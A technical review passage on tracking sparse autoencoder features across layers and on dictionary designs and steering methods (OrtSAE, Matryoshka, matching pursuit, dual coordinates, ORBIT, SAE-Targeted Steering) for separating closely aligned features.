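Most sparse autoencoders cover a single layer, so following a feature across layers requires finding its counterpart in the next layer's dictionary. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) matched features by cosine similarity in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. For each feature, they found the closest decoder direction in the previous layer's dictionary and in dictionaries for what the current layer adds. Repeating this layer by layer gives a graph of where a feature might come from.

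They tested the links in Gemma 2 2B by removing the matched earlier feature and checking whether the later one stopped activating. It stopped much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed a random one of the five closest, so even fairly similar earlier features were not interchangeable. When steering, they suppressed a topic more effectively by changing matched features in several layers than by changing only the starting features. Strengthening a topic this way tended to make the text less coherent.

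In the graphs, two features in a later layer can share the same closest match in the previous layer. This could mean that the model separated two concepts at that point, or only that the later layer's dictionary split one feature in two.

Cosine matching also misses many connections. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a feature already in the residual stream and a feature added by the feed-forward network together predict a feature after the layer. They removed the added feature and counted the effect as strong if the later feature changed by at least two standard deviations. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia 160M, they found 38,125 strong cases. In 88% of them, both earlier features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the later one. In a less complete test on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was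 54%.

High similarity was still informative, since the effect was strong in 70% of cases where the added feature had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the later feature. But a researcher who tracks the tea and coffee features only through their closest matches could miss most of what the next layer computes from them.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided matching by training one dictionary on activations from every layer. They found that a feature was often active at only one layer on a given token, and that the layer varied from token to token. They had expected a feature to stay active in later layers once it became active. Features stayed active over more layers in larger models.

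A dictionary of this kind gives each feature the same decoder direction at every layer, so it cannot show two directions diverging. If its tea and coffee directions have a similarity of 0.8 at one layer, they have the same similarity at every layer. The dictionary can only show that the model's activations move from one set of features to another.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder also learns one set of features for several layers, but each feature can have a different direction in each layer. With $x^\ell$ for the activation at layer ℓ, it computes

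$$z = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_\ell W^\ell x^\ell\Big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^\ell = b^\ell + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^\ell$$

The encoder combines all the layers into one code z, and the decoder rebuilds each layer separately from z. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that one feature can therefore describe a pattern that persists through several layers or changes between them.

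Crosscoders are well suited to following a close pair across layers, because the tea feature at layer 10 is by definition the same feature at layer 20. A researcher could calculate the cosine similarity of $d_1^\ell$ and $d_2^\ell$ at every layer and see whether it falls, say, from 0.8 to 0.3.

However, this would not show that steering one feature has the same result. The later decoder direction includes what normally accompanies the feature, such as information the model gets from other words in the text. If texts about tea often mention China, the later tea direction may contain some of the China direction, even though a push along the earlier tea direction wouldn't add it. A researcher would have to steer along $d_1^\ell$ and check whether the later activation changes along the later tea direction.

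*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) distinguishes acausal crosscoders, which rebuild the same layers they take as input, from causal crosscoders, which predict later layers from earlier ones. Causal crosscoders are closer to what steering requires, but they too learn from ordinary text, so their predictions may fail when a researcher steers one feature on its own.

A related method, the cross-layer transcoder, reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts what the feed-forward networks add at that layer and later ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined two public cross-layer transcoders and found that features that didn't resemble a single neuron generally had more than 80% of their decoder length in later layers. Pushing along a feature's direction in just one layer may therefore leave out much of what distinguishes the feature from its neighbour.

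### Evidence on close pairs

No published study appears to have steered each member of matched pairs of close sparse autoencoder features and tracked the effects through successive layers. Existing evidence shows that layers can separate directions and that a feature's effects vary with context, but not how often either happens with close pairs.

The closest evidence is about steering vectors built from examples. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared several such vectors at each layer of four models. For most kinds of vector, versions of the same vector from layers two apart had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, while those from layers eight apart had a similarity close to chance. But different vectors that were similar to each other in one layer were generally similar in other layers too, as if they had all rotated together.

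This suggests that similar directions don't usually drift apart with depth, but it doesn't show how later layers affect a vector added early on, because the researchers built a new vector for each layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) also found that concept directions turn a lot, with an average cosine similarity of 0.285 between a concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where it takes shape. Neither result means that two concepts separate, so a researcher should always compare the members of a pair at the same layer.

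A direct study could add a small vector along each decoder direction in the same context, record the change at every later layer, and calculate the cosine similarity between the two changes. Some layers may amplify almost any difference, so the study would need the same control as the steering test proposed earlier, which uses random directions that are as close to the coffee direction as the tea direction is.

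## Dictionaries trained to keep features apart

The angle between two features depends partly on how researchers train the autoencoder, so a different training objective can widen it. Some researchers penalise overlapping decoder directions. Others redesign the autoencoder so that a general concept and its special cases get separate features, without constraining the angles directly. These changes help with steering only if the new features' effects on the language model overlap less, and few of the experiments involve steering.

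### Penalising the closest neighbour

The penalty that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *OrtSAE* grows with each feature's similarity to its closest neighbour. Comparing all pairs of 65,536 features would take about two billion dot products at every training step. The researchers instead divide the features at random into eight groups of 8,192 and compare features only within a group:

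$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{j}\; d_i\cdot d_j\Big)^2$$

Here j runs over the other features in feature i's group. They multiply this penalty by 0.25 and add it to the usual loss of a BatchTopK autoencoder. The groups change at every step, so a given pair shares a group on about one step in eight. Because the group size is fixed, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of features rather than its square.

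The penalty counts only a feature's closest neighbour, so a feature with ten neighbours at a cosine similarity of 0.3 gets the same penalty as a feature with one such neighbour. But ten such neighbours can make a feature as hard to isolate as a single neighbour at 0.95 does. The penalty also doesn't push opposite directions apart, because their cosine similarity is negative.

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 70 active features per token. In the penalised dictionary, the average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than in an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, and nearly as low as for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues report 9% more distinct features. They call a feature unique if its similarity to every feature in the other dictionary is below 0.2. By this definition, 9% of the penalised features were unique, compared with 1.5%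 of the BatchTopK features.

Absorption fell by 65%. Composition, which the researchers measure by how well a meta-SAE can rebuild the decoder directions, fell by 15%. The drop in composition is weak evidence that the features match purer concepts, because a few shared parts can't rebuild directions that have little in common, so the score would fall for almost any dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions, whatever they represented. A more persuasive example is a BatchTopK feature that responded only to the word "Queen" and was close to a sum of two penalised features, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general.

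The remaining gain was a 6% improvement in removing spurious correlations. In this test, a classifier that should detect a person's profession has learned to rely on gender. The researchers set the gender features to zero and check how well the classifier then detects the profession. They repeated several of the measurements at layer 20 of the same model:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Similarity to closest neighbour | Absorption | Removal of spurious correlations |
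|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.371 | 0.144 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.322 |

OrtSAE had the lowest cosine similarity between features, but the Matryoshka autoencoder, which has no penalty on angles, had less absorption and removed the unwanted concept better. The order was the same in Llama 3 8B, so low cosine similarity can't be the only thing that makes suppression cleaner.

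RAVEL, another test in the same study, is closer to independent steering. It changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city, and checks whether the other attributes stay the same. OrtSAE, Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders scored about the same on it. Korznikov and colleagues did not test the simplest form of steering, which adds a multiple of one decoder direction to the model's activations.

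### Fitting the model to the dictionary

Miller and colleagues penalise the overlap of all pairs rather than only the closest ones, then retrain the language model to work with the resulting dictionary. They justify the penalty with a theorem, which assumes that an activation is exactly $x = Dz$ and that the correct output depends on $Az$, where $A$ turns feature activations into scores for the possible outputs. It also assumes that the model, which doesn't have access to $z$, estimates it by taking the dot product of $x$ with each decoder direction. This gives $D^\top x = Gz$, so the model's output depends on $AGz$ instead.

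Now add α to the activation of feature j. Let $Y_j$ be the correct output probabilities after this change and $\hat{Y}_j$ the model's. The scores behind them differ by $A(G - I)(z + \alpha e_j)$, where I is the identity matrix and $e_j$ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A softmax changes its output by at most half the change in its input. Separating the part that involves z from the part that involves α, and averaging over all n features, gives

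$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathbb{E}\lVert Y_j - \hat{Y}_j\rVert^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A\rVert^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\lVert (G-I)z\rVert^2 + \alpha^2 (n-1)\,\mu\Big)$$

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can lengthen a vector of length one, and μ is the mean squared cosine similarity over all pairs. The part with z is interference that exists without any steering. The part with α comes from the push.

The bound constrains little when the dictionary is large. The quantity $(n-1)\mu$ is the sum of a feature's squared similarities to all the others, averaged over features. By the Welch bound, it is at least n/m − 1, which is 27.4 for 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. If ‖A‖ and α are both 1, the steering part of the bound is then at least 13.7, well above 2, the largest possible squared distance between two lists of probabilities. Separating one pair of features also hardly changes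 the bound, since a neighbour at a similarity of 0.8 adds only 0.64 to a sum that averages at least 27.4.

The theorem also doesn't apply if later layers read features along their dual directions. Miller and colleagues checked the theorem numerically with 12 features in 8 dimensions, using the reading method it assumes. Less overlap between features brought the model's output closer to the correct one, though the error was well below the theorem's bound.

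Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. They started from a public TopK autoencoder for the middle of Gemma 2 2B and continued its training on mathematical word problems, with 20 active features per token. At each step, they drew 1,024 features at random and added λ times the sum of the squared dot products between them to the loss. They then froze the decoder, inserted the autoencoder into the model so that only its reconstruction reached the later layers, and trained the model's attention layers and the encoder to work with it. They ran this procedure without the penalty and with λ at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The model solved about the same number of problems at all four settings.

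To test steering, they found 12 features for men's first names and chose 30 word problems about a man. Wherever the man's name appeared, they set its feature to zero and set another name's feature to 200. Trying every ordered pair of names on every problem gave 3,960 swaps. The new name appeared in the solution 62.2% of the time without a penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one, rising with each increase in λ. The old name almost never appeared. In another swap, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about "Aquaman" but still correctly calculated how many pages he writes in a year.

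The share of correct names measures whether steering reaches its target. Two other measures better reflect the side effects. One is the share of the original solution's tokens that appear in the same order in the new solution, which should be high if only the name changes. The other is how much steering changes the set of features active during the solution, which should be low.

| Penalty λ | Wording kept | Change in features used |
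|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

Every increase in λ reduced the overlap between features, but the two weaker penalties made both measures worse, and the strongest improved them only slightly. If overlap were the main cause of these side effects, the weaker penalties should have helped too.

Miller and colleagues made similar swaps with five animals and five locations. The table shows how often the new word appeared, for several values of the inserted feature's activation:

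| Inserted activation | Animals, no penalty | Animals, strongest penalty | Locations, no penalty | Locations, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.3% | 48.7% | 42.1% | 22.9% |
| 50 | 92.2% | 91.2% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| 200 | 90.6% | 93.4% | 60.0% | 56.4% |
| 500 | 54.4% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 56.4% |

For animals, the penalty helped only at high activations. At an activation of 10, the old animal remained in 34% of solutions with the strongest penalty, compared with 15% without a penalty, which is a drawback for steering at low strengths. The penalty never helped for locations, perhaps partly because many solutions don't need to mention the place.

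In a smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B, a stronger penalty again made the new name appear more often. The old name didn't always disappear, but it disappeared more often with the two strongest penalties.

These are real steering tests, but they don't establish whether the penalty separates close features. Miller and colleagues don't report the cosine similarities between the name features, so those features may never have been close. The strongest penalty also left only about two thirds as many features in use, which may itself make a swap easier. Correct arithmetic is weak evidence of isolation, because the answer doesn't depend on the person's name. The researchers also retrained the language model in every condition, so the results don't show what a penalised dictionary would do in an unmodified model.

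### Separate levels for general and specific concepts

A penalty on the whole dictionary also pushes apart features that are never active together, such as those for green tea and black tea. Costa and Tolooshams assign such pairs an effective interference of zero, and the ordinary training objective does not reward separating them. Other designs are meant to capture what related concepts share in a separate feature.

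A Matryoshka autoencoder arranges its features in nested groups, like Russian dolls, and trains each group to rebuild the activation without the features outside it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the reconstruction part of the loss as a sum over the groups:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(\ell)} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}^{(\ell)}$ uses only the features in group ℓ. The smallest group has to do as well as it can with few features, so it tends to learn common, general concepts. Larger groups can add the details.

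This counteracts absorption. In the earlier proof, the general feature has decoder direction g and fires at strength 1 − δ on the model activation g + s, which also contains the specific concept. A higher δ means more absorption. If the smallest group contains only the general feature, it reconstructs g + s as (1 − δ)g, with a squared error of 1 + δ². This error rises from 1 without absorption to 2 with full absorption, so training now favors keeping the general feature active. The specific feature can then keep the direction s, which is perpendicular to g, even though the loss has no penalty on angles.

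The nested groups can cause a different kind of mixing, called feature hedging. Suppose the smallest group has room for a tea feature but not a milk feature, and many texts about tea mention milk. Mixing some of the milk direction into the tea direction then lowers the group's average error. Korznikov and colleagues give this as a weakness of the design, along with its need for about 50% more computation in training than an ordinary autoencoder.

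Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared several designs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. Some concepts tended to occur together, and others were special cases of a more general one. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true directions best and were best at detecting when a concept was present, but reconstructed the activations poorly. The true directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average similarity of about 0.15 between a direction and its closest neighbour. The benchmark therefore rewards designs for finding perpendicular directions and doesn't test how they handle concepts that a model represents in similar ways.

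*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) includes such concepts in a small test with 11 general concepts, three of which have three special cases each. Special cases of the same concept could have similar directions. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders mixed the special cases with their general concept. The Matryoshka autoencoder kept the two levels apart, but its directions for the special cases pointed partly away from each other, unlike the true directions. If this happened with green and black tea, steering towards green tea would also push against black tea.

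A hierarchical autoencoder builds the levels into its structure. In the version by Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), described in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, each general feature has its own small autoencoder with 16 or 64 special cases. This small autoencoder runs only when the general feature is active, and it selects a single special case. The reconstruction is

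$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j} \big( z_j d_j + y_j u_j \big)$$

where j runs over the active general features, $u_j$ is the direction of the selected special case and $y_j$ is its activation. A dog breed such as the corgi becomes the general dog direction plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. In the same way, a researcher could replace green tea with black tea by changing only $u_j$, without changing the amount of tea. Since each general feature selects only one special case, however, it can't represent both varieties at the same token.

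Muchane and colleagues also penalise overlap between encoder and decoder directions, for the general features only:

$$\frac{\lVert W^\top D - \text{diag}(W^\top D) \rVert_F}{n^2 - n}$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared cross-readings $w_i \cdot d_j$ with i ≠ j. This penalty fits the geometry of close features better than a penalty on decoder overlap. The decoder directions for tea and coffee can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 and add nothing to the penalty if their encoder directions are exact duals.

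As published, though, the penalty is extremely weak. With 16,384 general features and typical cross-readings of 0.02, it adds about 0.0000001 to the loss after weighting. By comparison, rebuilding an activation with a squared error of 10% adds 0.1, because the researchers scale activations to length one. They say they are unsure whether the penalty makes features easier to combine, but they found that it reduced the number of features that never activate.

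On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the hierarchical autoencoder reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK autoencoder and had less absorption. The features it used for translations of the same sentence were also more alike. Muchane and colleagues did not test steering. A low cross-reading would only limit how much steering changes the autoencoder's reading of coffee, and the language model's could still change.

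### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit replaces the encoder with a search. It takes the dot product of the activation with every decoder direction, selects the feature with the highest dot product, and subtracts that feature's contribution from the activation. It repeats this on the remainder, called the residual, until it has made a set number of selections.

Matching pursuit works very well when a text mentions only one of two close concepts. With tea at (1, 0) and coffee at (0.8, 0.6), as before, two units of coffee make the activation (1.6, 1.2). Its dot product is 1.6 with tea and 2 with coffee, so matching pursuit selects coffee. Subtracting two units of coffee leaves nothing, so tea correctly stays at zero.

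The method goes wrong when both concepts are present. With three units of tea and two of coffee, the activation is (4.6, 1.2):

| Step | Dot product with tea | Dot product with coffee | Selected | Residual afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 units of tea | (0, 1.2) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 units of coffee | (−0.58, 0.77) |

Tea's amount includes everything that lies along its direction, even the part that came from coffee. After the second step neither dot product is positive, so the search ends with 4.6 for tea and 0.72 for coffee instead of 3 and 2. Orthogonal matching pursuit, an older variant, corrects this by recalculating the amounts of all the selected features after each selection. Here it would find exactly 3 and 2.

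Recalculating the amounts doesn't help if the search has selected the wrong feature. Suppose the dictionary also has a feature for hot drinks, pointing halfway between tea and coffee. Its dot product with (4.6, 1.2) is 4.74, higher than for either drink. Matching pursuit selects the hot drinks feature first, then adds 0.1 units of tea and never selects coffee.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* trains autoencoders that use matching pursuit in place of an encoder. In a test with general and specific concepts, only this design recovered both the separation between levels and the similarity within them, though it too failed when the specific concepts were very similar. On image models, it reconstructed activations better than other autoencoders with the same number of active features. Its dictionaries had more overlap overall, but the features it selected for any one input overlapped less. This makes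 sense because matching pursuit subtracts each selected feature before choosing the next, which makes that feature's close neighbours less likely to be selected.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that, on artificial data, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations well without learning the true directions. It used the small chance overlaps between those directions to improve the reconstruction, so a more powerful search can produce a worse dictionary.

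Neither study tested steering. Matching pursuit doesn't change what a push does to the model, but it can make the push look more harmful than it is. If a text contains two units of coffee and a researcher adds five units of tea, the activation becomes (6.6, 1.2). Matching pursuit then gives 6.6 units of tea and 0.72 of coffee, although the push removed no coffee.

### Lower overlap without separate effects

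Training a new dictionary for an unmodified model changes only which pushes have their own feature, not how the model responds to any given push. Suppose green tea and black tea share a large general part and have a similarity of 0.8, as in the earlier example. Replacing black tea with green tea means adding a multiple of the difference between their directions. A dictionary with separate features for tea and for each variety would describe the same push as adding the green variety and subtracting the black one. Because the vector is the same, so are its side effects. The new dictionary may make the right push easier to find, but it can't make the model treat the two teas more independently.

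Low cosine similarity also doesn't guarantee that steering one concept leaves another unchanged. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* that multiplying a model's final activations by an invertible matrix, and adjusting its last step to compensate, can change the angles between features without changing any output. For example, one such matrix keeps the tea direction at (1, 0) and moves the coffee direction from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1), making them perpendicular. If the model originally read coffee along (0.8, 0.6), it must now read it along (0.8, 1) to give the same outputs. Adding one unit of tea therefore still raises the coffee reading by 0.8, even though the cosine similarity is now zero. Real models have less of this freedom in their earlier layers, where normalisation depends on an activation's length.

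A penalty can also move the overlap from the feature directions into their activations. Suppose the model represents tea as (1, 0) and coffee as (0.8, 0.6), and a penalty turns the dictionary's coffee feature to (0, 1). Two units of the model's coffee direction are then 1.6 units of the tea feature plus 1.2 units of the new coffee feature. The feature directions no longer overlap, but the tea feature is active on every text about coffee, and setting it to zero removes most of the coffee. In effect, the tea feature has become a feature for hot drinks. A researcher could detect this by checking whether co-activation rose as cosine similarity fell.

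Sometimes two similar features detect different things but have almost the same effect when steered. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined two features of a Pythia 160M dictionary with a decoder similarity of 0.74. One was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only seven times together. The researchers added each direction to the same prompts, at positions where neither feature was naturally active. This raised the score of the word "aim" by an average of 0.56 for one direction and 0.61 for the other, and the two effects had a cosine similarity of 0.943. The result covers only one pair and one target word, but it is among the few direct comparisons of steering with similar features. Forcing these directions apart could give the features different effects only by changing what at least one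 of them represents.

Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. Of the pairs with similar decoder directions that they analysed, about 21% were active at largely separate positions, but they tested steering only in the single example. Decoder similarity had a rank correlation of just 0.42 with the similarity of the features' descriptions, so a penalty on cosine similarity will treat many pairs alike even though some are much closer in meaning than others.

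A penalty is sometimes justified. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few active features mixes correlated concepts even when their true directions are perpendicular. If tea and milk often occur together, the learned tea direction may include part of the milk direction, even though the model's own tea direction doesn't. Removing that overlap would make steering more precise. Allowing more features to be active could also remove it, without forcing apart concepts that the model represents similarly.

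Other concepts can't all have perpendicular features in an accurate dictionary. The directions for the seven days of the week lie close to a cone in three dimensions, where at most three directions can be perpendicular to each other. A strong penalty would either push some day features off the cone, which makes the reconstruction worse, or replace them with a few features for the cone's axes. Steering towards Monday would then require combining those features.

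## Steering methods that correct for neighbours

A researcher who can't retrain the dictionary can still adjust the steering vector. Some methods calculate a correction from the angles between directions, while others first measure how each steering vector affects the model. One method instead adds a feature's neighbours to the steering vector. Several of these methods steer traits such as warmth or caution, using vectors computed from example texts rather than decoder directions, but the geometry is the same.

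### Setting each trait to a chosen amount

Ogasawara and colleagues collect texts that show a trait and texts that show its opposite, and use the difference between the two average activations as the steering vector. Instead of adding a fixed push, they set each trait to a chosen amount. Let the columns of D be the steering vectors, scaled to length one, and let W be the matrix of their dual directions. The calculation is equivalent to

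$$q = W^\top x \qquad\qquad x' = x + D(q' - q)$$

Here q lists how much of each trait the activation contains, and q' lists the amounts the researcher wants. The part of x outside the span of the steering vectors stays the same. The researchers rescale the amounts so that −1 and +1 match the averages of the two sets of example texts.

A simpler version would measure each trait by its plain dot product and set the traits one at a time, but setting the second trait would then change the first. Take tea and coffee at c = 0.8 again, with an activation of three units of tea and two of coffee. The goal is five units of tea and no coffee.

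| Procedure | Final activation | Dot product with tea | Dot product with coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set tea's dot product to 5, then coffee's to 0 | (1.22, −1.63) | 1.22 | 0 |
| Set coffee's dot product to 0, then tea's to 5 | (5, −1.44) | 5 | 3.14 |
| Set the dual coordinates to 5 and 0, in either order | (5, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| Set both dot products together | (5, −6.67) | 5 | 0 |

The dual coordinates remove the dependence on order, but they only determine how far to push. The push still goes along the original steering vectors, so a later layer that reads coffee along $d_2$ still gets a reading of 4.

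The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with pairs of traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, whose steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87. They scored each trait by the difference in logits between the multiple-choice answer that shows the trait and the one that doesn't. To measure interference, they held one trait's setting fixed, varied the other's, and calculated the standard deviation of the first trait's score, which would be zero if there were no interference.

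| Trait measured | Trait varied | Ordinary addition | Dot products, measured trait set first | Dot products, measured trait set last | Dual coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Coordination | 2.17 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 1.11 |
| Coordination | Power | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Average of five similar pairs | | 1.51 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

Dual coordinates roughly halved the interference, but setting the measured trait last, by its plain dot product, nearly removed it for the closest pair. If later layers read power along its dual direction, fixing the dual coordinate should have kept the answers about power steady. Fixing the plain dot product kept them much steadier, which suggests that this model reads the two traits along overlapping directions. The two other pairs with similarities of at least 0.75 show the same pattern, while pairs that include seeking wealth mostly do not.

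These results support setting both dot products together, as in the last row of the tea and coffee table. That requires pushing along the dual directions, which at a similarity of 0.87 are about twice as long as the originals.

On Qwen3-8B, the researchers measured how far they could move one trait's score while holding the other at a high or low setting. Dual coordinates gave a larger average range than addition when the other trait was set low (0.69 against 0.54), but a smaller one when it was set high (0.38 against 0.62). With power set high, the range for coordination fell from 1.08 with addition to 0.02 with dual coordinates.

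Like any method that uses dual directions, this one requires the steering vectors to be linearly independent. If they are nearly parallel, the measured amount of each vector is very noisy, and the method makes large changes to the activation to correct amounts that aren't actually present.

### Making the directions perpendicular

Another option is to replace the steering vectors with perpendicular ones. The standard procedure, Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, keeps the first direction and removes from each later direction any component along the earlier ones. If tea comes first, the new directions are (1, 0) for tea and (0, 1) for coffee. If coffee comes first, it stays at (0.8, 0.6) and tea becomes (0.6, −0.8). In either order, the second direction turns by 53 degrees.

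A symmetric version, named after Löwdin, spreads the change equally. *LOCU* (2026), a method for training a policy under several constraints, uses it in the form

$$E = D\,(D^\top D)^{-1/2}$$

Reordering the columns of D in the formula only reorders the results. Tea becomes (0.89, −0.45) and coffee becomes (0.45, 0.89), each turned by 27 degrees. As *Coherence, superposition, and Löwdin symmetric orthogonalization* (2022) explains, no other set of perpendicular directions is closer to the originals. Even so, at c = 0.99 each direction has to turn by 41 degrees.

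Perpendicular pushes don't guarantee separate effects, because the model's readers stay where they were. The table gives the change in the coffee reading for each unit by which the tea reading rises:

| Push for tea | If later layers read along the decoder directions | If later layers read along the dual directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original direction | +0.8 | 0 |
| Symmetric direction | +0.5 | −0.5 |
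| Dual direction | 0 | −0.8 |

The symmetric direction is a reasonable compromise when the researcher doesn't know how the model reads the two features, because its worst case is the least severe of the three. Gram–Schmidt gives tea its original direction and coffee its dual direction, or the reverse, so it protects only one of them, whichever way the model reads them.

Removing the overlap also removes whatever the two concepts share. At c = 0.8, 64% of the coffee direction's squared length lies along the tea direction, and at c = 0.87, 76% does. If the shared part is "hot drink", the new coffee direction mostly represents how coffee differs from tea. This direction is useful for replacing one with the other, but not for adding coffee to a text that mentions no drink.

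Some of the overlap may remain after the correction. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make a model less sycophantic without making it colder. Suppressing sycophancy alone cut the share of warm answers from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding the warmth vector raised it only to 30%, while setting both traits with dual coordinates raised it to 43% at the same level of sycophancy. Even after the transformation, the average activations for sycophantic and cold answers were close together. The researchers conclude that the two traits overlap in ways that two vectors can't capture.

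A version that added fixed amounts to the dual coordinates reached 42%. Mathematically, this is the same as ordinary addition with different strengths, so much of the improvement may come from better strengths.

### Rotating within a shared subspace

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, steer several traits with a single rotation. From example texts, they compute two directions for each trait k: the difference between the averages, $b_k$, and the main direction in which the differences vary. They then use a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find perpendicular axes for a set of vectors, to build one subspace that contains all these directions. The activation splits into a part inside this subspace, $x_{in}$, and a part outside it, $x_{out}$. The method leaves $x_{out}$ alone and turns $x_{in}$ towards a target:

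$$t = \sum_k \max(0,\, -b_k \cdot x)\; b_k \qquad\qquad x' = x_{out} + \lVert x_{in} \rVert \frac{t}{\lVert t \rVert}$$

A trait counts towards the target only if the activation points away from it. If no trait counts, the activation stays the same. To suppress a trait, the researcher reverses the sign of $b_k$. The rotation preserves the activation's length, so it does not shrink the model's other readings the way a long push does. An optional small push afterwards strengthens traits that the rotation barely changes.

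The decomposition drops an axis for nearly parallel traits only if their directions are almost identical, with a cosine similarity $c$ within about two trillionths of 1. The calculation doesn't divide by $1 - c^2$, so it doesn't amplify noise as dual coordinates do. But it also doesn't separate the directions, because its target is a sum of the original ones.

Suppose a researcher wants more tea and less coffee, and the activation's component in the plane of the tea and coffee directions is (−1, 4). Leaving out each trait's second direction, the dot products are −1 for tea and 1.6 for coffee, so the target direction is $d_1 - 1.6\,d_2$, or (−0.28, −0.96). Rotating the component to this direction gives (−1.15, −3.96). The coffee dot product falls from 1.6 to −3.3 as intended, but the tea dot product also falls, from −1 to −1.15.

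The experiments used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini rated each trait from 0 to 10. For pairs of personality traits in Llama 3.2 3B, the average rating was 1.76 without steering, 2.50 with ordinary addition and 4.03 with ORBIT. Rotating for one trait after another had little effect, and the results depended on the order. Rotating for empathy first and sycophancy second gave ratings of 6.75 for empathy and 1.88 for sycophancy, and reversing the order gave 7.31 and 2.00. Rotating for both traits jointly gave 8.75 and 3.44.

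These tests show that ORBIT can strengthen several traits at once, which is different from changing one without affecting its neighbour. One test raised a casual tone from 1.50 to 8.19 while lowering an expert tone from 7.31 to 1.41. But casual writing tends to sound less expert anyway, so this pair doesn't test whether the method can separate similar concepts. Even the two tones that the paper describes as redundant, with a cosine similarity of 0.46, are much further apart than tea and coffee. The ratings also cover only the steered traits.

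### Measuring effects before choosing the push

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, by Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, introduces SAE-Targeted Steering. The method measures how the rest of the model responds to steering, which angles can't show. The researchers steer Gemma 2 2B along a vector and let it write short texts. They then run the texts through the model again without steering and record how much the average activation of each of 16,384 features has changed. Because the second run is unsteered, the measurement reflects what the steered model wrote rather than what the encoder computes from an unusual activation.

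The measured effect of steering along a feature can differ greatly from what activates it. For example, one feature was active on the month in dates such as "1st of January", but steering along it made the model write the digits of years.

The researchers measured 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger dictionary, and fitted a linear map from a vector v to the feature changes y. They then chose a steering vector from the map:

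$$\hat{y} = M^\top v + b \qquad\qquad v = \frac{M y^*}{\lVert M y^* \rVert} - \frac{M b}{\lVert M b \rVert}$$

The vector y* lists the desired changes. In SAE-Targeted Steering, it has a 1 for the target feature and zeros elsewhere, so the first term is the direction that the map predicts will raise that feature the most. The second term counteracts b, the changes that steering tends to cause regardless of the vector.

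GPT-4o mini rated the resulting texts for topic and coherence, and the researchers scaled each rating to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied the two. The average product over nine topics was 0.13 for ordinary decoder steering, 0.22 for a difference of averages and 0.36 for the new method. For London, decoder steering scored 0.01 and the new method 0.54.

The formula doesn't cancel the effect on a feature's neighbours, although it is meant to reduce side effects. If the columns of M for tea and coffee have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the vector for tea should raise coffee 80% as much as tea. If the columns are nearly parallel, their vectors are nearly the same.

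Using the pseudoinverse of M to cancel the neighbours scored only 0.12, slightly below ordinary decoder steering. This method finds the vector whose predicted effect is closest to raising tea and changing nothing else. Chalnev and colleagues think their simpler formula already accounts for side effects indirectly, because they measured each vector at the strength that raised the model's loss by 0.5. Vectors that disrupt many features were therefore applied more weakly and show smaller effects in the map. The pseudoinverse also relies heavily on directions with small measured effects, where measurement error matters most.

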